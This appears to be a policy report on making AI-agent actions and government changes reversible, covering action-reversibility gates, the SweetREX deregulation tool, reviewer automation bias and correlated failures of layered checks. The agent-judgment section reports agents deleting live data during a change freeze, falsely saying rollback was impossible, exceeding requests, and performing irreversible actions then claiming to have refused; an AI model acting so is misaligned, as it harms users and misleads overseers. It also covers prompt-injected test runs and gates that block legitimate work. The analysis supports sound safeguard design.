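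Published work on agents rarely covers how to recover from their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents and found that 40 made clear how the agent used its tools, but only two made clear how anyone would recover from a mistake. Companies may have recovery controls that they don't publish, so a government buying an agent would have to ask about them.

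### Classifying an agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, built a gate that looks up each action an agent proposes and assigns it to one of five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
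| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

An action can be undone only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The gate treats unrecognised actions as irreversible.

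Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands to edit a file or send a payment. They put 333 in the "no effect" class. Of the remaining 203, they judged 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained an attacker's planted instructions. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, which requires approval before any action that writes data, would have done so in 18.

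All 11 extra cases came from the gate treating a visit to an unapproved web page as a possible leak once the agent has read any data. Such a visit can leak data because the web address itself can carry it out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate scored 18, the same as the simpler rule. The gate did not reduce interruptions. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. On this evidence, watching for leaks helps, but sorting actions by reversibility works only about as well as asking before every write.

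The classes are also uncertain. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 were more pessimistic. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools originally classed as restorable in that class, which matters most because it lets an agent act without asking. A single AI-assisted review can't settle which ratings are right, but it suggests that it is easy to class too many tools as restorable.

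In one recovery experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

In another experiment, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the row. A reviewer who checked only that the earlier state had been restored would have approved the deletion. Reviewers also need to check that legitimate later work has survived.

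The same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. When researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, they could recover the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the draft was in a rich-text editor, they lost it in all three browsers. They chose these tests to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in general.

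Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, took a stricter approach. Their gate searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one, and gives each step a score:

score = confidence that the step works × (1 − share of value lost)

The lowest-scoring step sets the score for the whole sequence, and the gate blocks any sequence below 0.8. For instance, if cancelling a booking costs 25% of its price, the score is at most 0.75, so the agent can't make the booking.

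Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. The gate improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Qwen3.5-27B had the best airline score without the gate, but adding the gate lowered that score from 0.66 to 0.54 and its retail score from 0.38 to 0.17. Customers often want something that can't be undone, such as the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, and a gate that refuses all such requests will block useful work. The task score does not measure how much harm the gate prevented, so the benefit could be larger than it looks.

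### When the agent judges for itself

Agents can mistake a permanent change for a reversible one, or a reversible change for a permanent one, which is a reason not to let them decide what can be undone, even though that would be simpler. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*.

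Replit's AI agent was wrong to advise that a rollback wouldn't work. The software engineer Vanlightly describes how Lemkin ignored that advice, ran the rollback and got the data back. The Stack found that Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. According to LatestLY, Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so part of the remedy was to give users something closer to a staging environment.

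Other agents have destroyed data without recognising the danger. The Decoder reports that in a handful of cases in 2026, GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories when it had unrestricted access and was trying to set up a temporary folder. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an investor who lost almost every file on his Mac to a command that bypasses the Trash.

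Testing had given only a partial warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor at finishing tasks without overwriting users' data, but the new models were more likely to go beyond what users had asked for. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions.

An agent that undoes its own changes also has to distinguish them from other people's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5 to reverse its own changes while protecting the user's, and that the model did this much better than GPT-5.4. But in a separate check on coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own.

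Reversibility can also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which a user's request could refer to more than one record. Agents went ahead more readily when they could undo the action, and most seldom told the user that the request was ambiguous. A user who doesn't know the agent guessed has no reason to check, and may not try to undo the action until it is too late. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, one model often mentioned the other matching record, but only after cancelling. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a more serious pattern, in which agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

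The gate should rely on tested recovery procedures and its own log of what the agent did. If an agent says after an accident that the data is gone, an engineer should try the rollback anyway, preferably on a copy.

### What a way back is worth

Suppose a change will, in each of two periods, either gain 10 (with probability 0.6) or lose 12 (with probability 0.4). The expected gain per period is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If someone learns before the second period whether the change is good or bad, and is still free to choose, they will keep a good change and avoid a bad one, so the expected gain for that period is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

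| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Wait, and learn the truth meanwhile | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt now, with a free way back | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step. The OECD credits the idea to two works from 1974, one by Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In the example, the quasi-option value is the value of waiting with new information minus the value of waiting without it, or 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.

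An irreversible change can still be worth adopting now. If the first period brought a certain gain of 8 instead of an expected 1.2, adopting the change now would be worth 9.2 even though it could not be undone, and waiting would be a mistake.

The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish cases where information arrives whatever the decision from cases where only adoption provides it. The second case is common in systems without a staging environment. For example, keeping the old earnings limit for another year won't show how claimants respond to a new one. Waiting is then worth 1.2, which is less than even irreversible adoption, at 2.4.

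Fisher and Hanemann thought that having to act in order to learn was less common than it seemed, at least for environmental decisions. An oil company may have to drill to learn whether a field contains oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it. Similarly, an official can count the households just above a proposed limit, and an engineer can run a new tax program in shadow mode. Anyone who proposes waiting should say what people will learn in the meantime and how.

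When the government can learn whether a change is good only by adopting it, a small first stage can provide most of the benefit. Suppose the government applies the change irreversibly to 1% of people, learns from them whether it is good, and extends it to everyone only if it is. The first period is worth 0.012. The second is worth 6, minus 0.048 for the chance that the 1% remain stuck with a bad rule. The total is about 5.96, almost as much as if the government could learn the truth without applying the change to anyone. This works only if 1% is enough to show whether the change is good, which it isn't for rare harms or for harms that appear only at full scale.

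A way back is useful only if someone notices the harm and acts in time. If the chance of that is q, adopting with a way back is worth

2.4 + 4.8 × q

If waiting would reveal the truth, adopting the change is better than waiting only when q is above 75%. A promise to reverse a bad change is therefore worth little without measurements and stopping rules. The promise also doesn't protect people during the first period, when there is a 40% chance of losing 12. If that loss is a death or a ruined business, an average is a poor basis for the decision.

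### Closing a switch and repealing a law

Operators can usually close a switch within seconds of opening it, but not always. In September 2003, a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy failed after touching a tree. The operators could not reconnect it because the angle between the voltages at its two ends had grown too large. Less than half an hour later, almost all of Italy lost power.

Restoring a power grid takes far longer than resetting a switch. After the Iberian blackout of 2025, some areas had no power for up to 16 hours, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so operators have to begin with a few "black-start" units that don't, then reconnect stations and customers gradually. Some of these units failed to start, but people still regarded the recovery as very quick for an outage of that size.

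A gate should class an action by the worst state the grid could plausibly reach before an operator reacts. The existence of a "close switch" command is not enough to make "open switch" restorable. The same command may be restorable on a quiet night and irreversible on a heavily loaded afternoon.

Legislators can repeal a law as easily as they passed it, but repeal doesn't undo the decisions people made while it was in force. Suppose the government lowers the €20,000 earnings limit to €18,000 and reverses the decision a year later. It can repay €500 to every household that lost the benefit. But a household that worked fewer hours to stay under the new limit kept the benefit, so it gets no repayment, even though someone in it may have given up a promotion.

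Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much of the harm from a change refunds can undo. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated calculation, without AI, to claim money back from people who had received benefits. The calculation took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to have claimed too much.

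A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had used an unlawful method to claim at least A$1.73 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government could cancel the debts and return the money because it had a record of each payment, but it had no record of who had borrowed, sold possessions or gone without to pay.

The government settled a court case over the scheme by paying another A$112 million, including legal costs, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Together these payments equal more than three quarters of what it had wrongly collected, so a plan that budgeted only for refunds would have fallen far short. Payments also could not undo all of the harm. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government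 pursued them for debts.

### Why sunset clauses often fail to end a law

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so they don't need a majority to repeal it. In principle, this gives them the second-period choice in the example above.

Legislatures often renew laws that were written to expire. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually.

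By the time a temporary law is due to expire, an agency has hired staff to run it, and people and companies have planned around it. They can say exactly what they would lose if it ended, while those who would gain may not realize they would. Legislators may also fear blame if they let a security power lapse shortly before an attack. If nobody has measured the law's effects, legislators know little more about them than they did when they passed it.

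Legislators can deal with the last problem by writing the evaluation into the law, including what to measure and who will publish the results before the vote. A sunset clause may do more harm than good for a permanent programme that people need to plan around, such as a pension.

The same idea can make it safer to repeal regulations that an AI selects. A legislature could suspend a safety rule for three years instead of repealing it, and the rule would then return unless legislators confirmed the repeal. The government would have to keep enough inspectors to enforce the rule again. The trial would probably understate the harm of repeal, because companies that expect the rule to return may keep following it.

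### How the way back closes

A data migration can make a reversible change irreversible within hours. Over a weekend in April 2018, the British bank TSB moved the records of its 5.2 million or so customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed when people began to use it, and many could not reach their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

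A bank moving to a new system can abandon the move and carry on with its old records until the new system opens. Once customers have made payments on the new system, the old records are out of date. To go back, the bank has to copy every new payment into the old format, using software that must already be written and tested. TSB stayed on the new platform and repaired it.

A bank can keep a migration reversible for longer by moving a few thousand customers first, or by writing each new transaction to both the old and new systems. Both methods cost money and introduce new faults, since the two sets of records can become inconsistent.

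Even without a migration, the way back gradually closes. A tax agency that wants to return to its old program needs a machine that still runs it, a working method for bringing its data up to date, and staff who understand it. Suppose that each of these has a 3% chance of disappearing every month, independently of the others, and that nobody replaces what is lost. The chance that all three remain is 0.97 raised to the power of three times the number of months:

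| Months after the switch | Chance that the way back still works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 12 | 33% |
| 24 | 11% |

Real losses can be much faster than these invented rates. The IRS lost a quarter of its IT staff in one year. Budgets make the decline worse, because the savings used to justify the new system usually include shutting down the old one.

A change is reversible in practice only if it can still be undone when the harm is discovered. A fault in a year-end routine may not appear for 12 months. If there is a 33% chance that the change can still be undone by then, adopting it in the earlier example is worth 2.4 + 4.8 × 0.33, or about 4. Waiting is worth more, at 6, if it would reveal the truth. By the time researchers published their evidence on Universal Credit and mental health, the old benefits were no longer a practical alternative for most new claimants.

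An agency can slow the decline by continuing to feed live inputs to the old program after the switch, which keeps its data current and shows that it still runs. The agency should also rehearse switching back every few months, with the staff who would do it. Any claim that a change is reversible should expire on a set date and be renewed only after a successful rehearsal. In the example, being able to switch back raises the value of adoption from 2.4 to 7.2, so the agency could justify spending up to 4.8 to maintain that ability.

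An AI agent can quickly make a change hard to undo by building other changes on top of it. Suppose an agent makes ten changes a week to a benefits system, and engineers find a fault in one of them eight weeks after it was made. By then, about 80 later changes are in place. Restoring a snapshot from before the faulty change would erase all of them, and removing only the faulty change may break those that depend on it. The agency should therefore record which changes depend on which, and stop the agent from building on a change that is still under observation.

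## Human review when an AI proposes thousands of legal changes

A government often can't forecast the effects of a legal change or fully undo them later, so it depends heavily on the officials who review the proposal and can reject it. SweetREX, the AI tool that US officials built to pick out regulations for deletion, would have given reviewers far more proposals than they could study closely.

### How SweetREX worked

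The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025. DOGE staff developed it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and planned to offer it to other agencies. WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming* reports that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models. A July 2025 Washington Post story, reposted in JL's *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (2025), reports that DOGE wanted to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026.

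HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law, describes software that gave a model the text of each section of a regulation and the statutes cited as its legal authority. The model marked each section as "statutorily required" or not and explained why. It could also mark single clauses for deletion.

The model had nine criteria. Several were legal, such as whether the regulation went beyond the best reading of the statute. Others called for policy judgments, such as whether the costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the public benefits. A statute rarely contains evidence of those costs and benefits, and HUD's description of the model's inputs doesn't mention any other source for it.

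Even a correct finding that the law doesn't require a rule is a weak reason to delete it, because Congress often sets an aim and leaves the details to an agency. Suppose a statute requires subsidised homes to be safe, and a regulation requires a smoke alarm in every bedroom. The alarms save lives even though the statute doesn't mention them. DOGE estimated that 12% of regulations were not required by law but were needed by agencies. That is 24,000 of the 200,000, and officials would have had to recognise each one.

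HUD's staff received the results as spreadsheets, with one section per row. Langmack (2025), a DOGE official at HUD, circulated them with instructions in May and June. Reviewers had these main choices:

| Model's finding | Reviewer's answer | Outcome | Reason requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree | Delete | None |
| Not required | Disagree | Keep | 3–4 sentences |
| Required | Agree | Keep | None |
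| Required | Disagree | Delete | 1 sentence |

Reviewers could also exclude a section for procedural reasons. But the instructions treated the proposed deletions as "the default case" and don't explain what happened to blank rows. If the software followed the default, a blank row counted as approval at this stage. The spreadsheet had columns for policy and legal sign-off, but the software ignored them, so a missing sign-off would not have stopped it from drafting a repeal. Lawyers still had to edit that draft and send it to the White House office that reviews regulations.

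One HUD employee told the Post that the model had wrongly flagged several regulations as based on a misreading of the law. In a couple of places, the model had misread the statute. Nobody has published an error rate, so it is impossible to tell whether such mistakes were rare.

### Did anyone repeal a rule on its advice?

DOGE reported "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, but a HUD spokesperson told the Post that the department had not completed any. In 2026, FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cited a source familiar with the released documents, who said that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, showed whether HUD had repealed anything based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems doesn't list the tool.

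The answer was still unknown in late 2026, partly because HUD had withheld many of the records. Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, accuses the department of inventing a legal privilege for AI material. In *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*, Democracy Forward announced a lawsuit to obtain records from HUD and the State Department.

Deregulation has gone more slowly than DOGE planned. The government's 2026 programme targets 702 rules, according to Revell (2026) in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. That is far below DOGE's 100,000, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because one rule can change many sections.

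Other agencies are pursuing the same idea. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* says a Transportation Department official told staff that Gemini could draft a rule in 20 minutes.

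### What a reviewer can check in two and a half hours

DOGE estimated that removing 100,000 regulations by existing methods would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours per regulation. It promised to save 93% of that time, which would leave about 2.5 hours per regulation. The Post could not find the source of these figures.

According to HUD's documents, the time lawyers spend on each section would fall from 30 hours to 1.2. They would spend half an hour on the draft proposal, 12 minutes on the public's comments and half an hour on the final rule. FedScoop reports that the total for legal and policy staff would fall from 36 hours to 2.4, which leaves 1.2 hours for policy staff.

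In that time, a policy official could read a short section, compare it with the statute and catch a plain misreading. The official would have little time to find out why the agency wrote the rule, how courts have interpreted it, or which other rules refer to it. For the smoke alarms, the official would need to ask fire inspectors and might wait days for an answer.

At 1.2 hours each, reviewing the 1,083 sections at HUD would have taken about 1,300 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for 16 people. DOGE didn't report how many people took part in the review. Four people working full time for two weeks would have had about 18 minutes per section.

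HUD also had fewer people to do the work. Its workforce shrank by 29% in 2025, according to a GAO report described in *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (Bracken, 2026). Its legal office had lost 39% of its staff by June of that year (Revolving Door Project, *DOGE*, 2026).

If proposed deletions take effect unless a reviewer objects, a shortage of reviewers leads to more deletions. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 50 are mistakes. Reviewers check 400 deletions, including 20 of the mistakes, and catch 10. The other 40 mistaken deletions take effect.

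| Rule for unreviewed proposals | Mistaken deletions | Sound deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 40 | 950 |
| Keep | 10 | 380 |

Keeping unreviewed regulations prevents 30 mistaken deletions but delays 570 sound ones. The delay is a real drawback, but the agency can still make those deletions later. Restoring a wrongly repealed regulation usually takes a new rulemaking.

### The arguments for and against

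DOGE's best argument is that the review would not happen without AI. 3.6 million hours is a year's work for 2,000 people at 1,800 hours each, and no government would assign that many people to read old rules. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, told the Post that AI was a logical way to make progress within one presidential term. HUD's spokesperson said the aim was to add to the judgment of staff, not replace it.

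Critics doubt that a model can make these judgments. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that recent Supreme Court doctrine on agencies' powers is too vague for a model to apply. Another FedScoop source expected models to give deregulators the answer they seemed to want. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, told the Post that a careless repeal may not save companies much, because they are reluctant to ignore a rule that the government has repealed illegally.

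DOGE's argument is convincing for rules that cover defunct programmes or only repeat a statute, because a reviewer can check those quickly. It is much weaker for the 24,000 regulations that agencies need but the law doesn't require.

The designer of a tool may also count on later reviewers to catch its mistakes. Another DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, built an AI tool to pick out contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica found that it had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. Lavingia acknowledged flaws but knew that others would vet the list. A reviewer could easily have caught the valuation error, since the contracts would have totalled $37 billion, but a misread statute is harder to spot.

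### How often people accept wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 73% of the time. Small payments for correct answers, combined with immediate feedback, made them more likely to overrule it.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

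People can accept more of an AI's mistakes when disagreeing with it takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In its spreadsheet, HUD asked anyone who wanted to keep a regulation against the model's advice to write three or four sentences, but asked for nothing from those who agreed to delete it.

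None of these tasks was legal review, and a housing lawyer who knows the statute may do better. But nobody could tell the HUD reviewers right away which of their answers were wrong, and that kind of feedback helped in the first experiment.

### Public comment as a further check

US law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule or repeal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones before it acts. This procedure, called notice and comment, lets people tell the agency things that it and its AI do not know. A fire inspector who reads the smoke-alarm proposal can describe what happened in buildings without alarms. Because this evidence doesn't come from the statutes that the model read, it can expose a mistake that the model and a hurried official share.

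Some repeals skip the usual comment round. SweetREX drafted both an ordinary proposal and a direct final rule, which takes effect unless it draws significant objections, and HUD's reviewers recommended which to use. A reviewer who wrongly thought a deletion was routine could therefore recommend the direct final rule and weaken public comment as a second check.

The public also struggles to respond to a large number of proposals. A tenants' group with two lawyers can't answer a thousand of them in a couple of months, and many people who benefit from a rule don't know it exists.

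Agencies now also use AI to read public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. Because comments are not votes, new evidence from one inspector may matter more than the same letter sent by 40,000 people, and a count of opinions would hide that evidence.

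SweetREX would have grouped comments by argument and let officials choose which arguments to include in the final rule. If it filed the inspector's letter under "general safety concerns", officials might answer the general concern without ever seeing the evidence. The lawyers could read about a dozen of 100,000 comments in their 12 minutes, so they would have little chance of noticing that the evidence was missing. And if the same model proposed the deletion and summarised the objections, it could make the same mistake about the rule both times.

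AI could also improve this step. Tired staff can easily miss one comment letter among 100,000, but a model that searches for unusual evidence might find it. Officials should then read the smallest groups of comments in full, since duplicates tend to end up in the largest groups.

Agencies that skimp on review also risk losing in court. They must explain their decisions and, according to Tech Policy Press, may not fully decide the outcome in advance, which makes deletion by default hard to defend. But courts act late. In spring 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in under 120 characters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About a year later, a judge blocked the resulting cuts of roughly $100 million, ruled them unconstitutional and criticised the use of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg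 Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

### Ohio, Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

Ohio has used an AI tool for several years to search its administrative code for outdated or duplicate text and for rules that require people to appear in person. State officials credit it with helping to remove about 2.2 million words. A reviewer can check most of these suggestions by comparing two passages. In July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered a more ambitious review, using AI to search all the state's regulations for requirements that go beyond the statute. This test is close to SweetREX's main one and has the same weakness.

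The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when its cabinet approved an office to help write and amend laws with AI. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The planned system connects laws to court rulings and public services, which could give reviewers evidence of a law's effects that SweetREX's reviewers lacked. But the country's national assembly is largely advisory, so fewer people outside the government can stop a mistake.

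### When proposals arrive faster than reviews

Software security shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. The ledger may omit some repairs, and writing a repair takes longer than reading a report, but the maintainers are clearly far behind.

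A backlog builds in any office where proposals arrive faster than people can review them. If an AI sends 100 a week and staff can properly review 40, then 3,120 are waiting after a year, and clearing them would take another 78 weeks even if no more arrived. Managers will be tempted to shorten each review. Where proposed deletions take effect by default, an unread proposal can remove a regulation, whereas an unread report of a software flaw leaves the program unchanged.

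### Making bulk review more reliable

An agency can estimate the error rate by fully reviewing a random sample. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 deletions, and independent lawyers spend the full 36 hours on each of 300. That takes 10,800 hours, or 3% of the time needed to review them all. If they find no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate at no more than about 1%, which could still mean 100 bad deletions. If they find 15 mistakes, the batch probably contains between 300 and 800 bad deletions, and the agency should send it back. Rules that protect life need a separate and larger sample, because a low average could hide a high error rate among them.

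Managers can test whether ordinary reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. Suppose managers hide 20 wrong deletions in a batch and reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If the reviewers also catch 30 real mistakes, the batch probably began with about 50, and about 20 remain. This estimate of the remaining mistakes will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones. Managers also have to remove every planted deletion before anyone publishes the batch.

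Reasons should cite the exact text of the statute. Software can require the model to quote the words it relies on and confirm that they exist. This catches invented quotations but not misread ones, so the reviewer should also have to mark the passage that settles the question, in at least some cases before seeing the model's answer. Approving a deletion should take as much work as refusing one.

These measures work only if reviewers have enough time, so the agency has to limit the number of proposals. Ten lawyers who each have 1,500 hours a year can spend 36 hours on each of about 417 proposals. If using AI for research safely halves the time per proposal, they can review about 833. An agency could set its limit this way and raise it when samples and planted errors show that faster reviews are just as accurate. A regulation should stay in force until someone has reviewed the proposal to change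 it.

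## Whether several weak checks add up to a strong one

No single check catches every bad change, so an agency will usually require a proposal to pass several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same bad changes.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose a change takes effect only if three checks all approve it, and each check misses 10% of bad changes. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a bad change is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

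Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in a database that all three use. Engineers call this share beta (β). If each check misses a fraction q of bad changes, the beta-factor model puts the fraction that all n checks miss at about

β × q + ((1 − β) × q)ⁿ

The first term covers failures from the shared cause, and the second covers cases where every check fails for its own reasons. For the three checks, the result is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2%, twenty times the figure for independent checks. If an AI proposes 1,000 changes and 50 are bad, about one bad change will get through. With independent checks, one would get through in every twenty such batches.

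| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding more checks of the same kind after the second barely lowers the combined miss rate. Reducing β, the share of misses common to all the checks, from 20% to 5% would bring the combined miss rate for three checks down to 0.6%. Halving each check's own miss rate instead would bring it down to 1%. According to a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, improving the individual parts and using a different type of system is often better than trying to make similar parts less dependent.

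Engineers long estimated β from expert judgment and nuclear data. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives 0.5% to 5% for programmable equipment and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups.

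Those figures describe valves and gas detectors, so the 20% used here for reviewers and simulators is only an illustration. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every component at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, but a real one might defeat only two checks out of three.

### Programs that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, which decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

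Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

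In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They included 48 programs from five agent systems, written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs, including some from different companies' agents, made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

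Taking a majority vote among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131, but more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which any two good ones can outvote. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs share a mistake, and nearly all of the other trios seem to have had the same fault, since they failed on about 416 inputs on average and the worst failed on 419.

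Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern with twelve mostly older models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, that share was only 24%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second check would be most useful.

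On legal questions, a vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A gate that stops a change when any model objects can act on a correct objection that a vote would override, but it will also stop many more good changes.

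*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) pooled objections in this way. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. Pooling helped, but the systems still tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, their individual scores imply that fewer than one error in 6,000 would have escaped all eleven, but seven in 100 did. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that a careful reader should have asked about. The study did not measure false alarms.

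### What independence requires

Weak checks need separate data to add up to a strong one. NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) lists common inputs among the ways that one cause can disable several pieces of equipment. The gate that used customers' meters to check solar exports worked because an attacker could not alter the meters. A model that reviews code also needs something to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer without an outside specification "checks the code against itself, not against intent".

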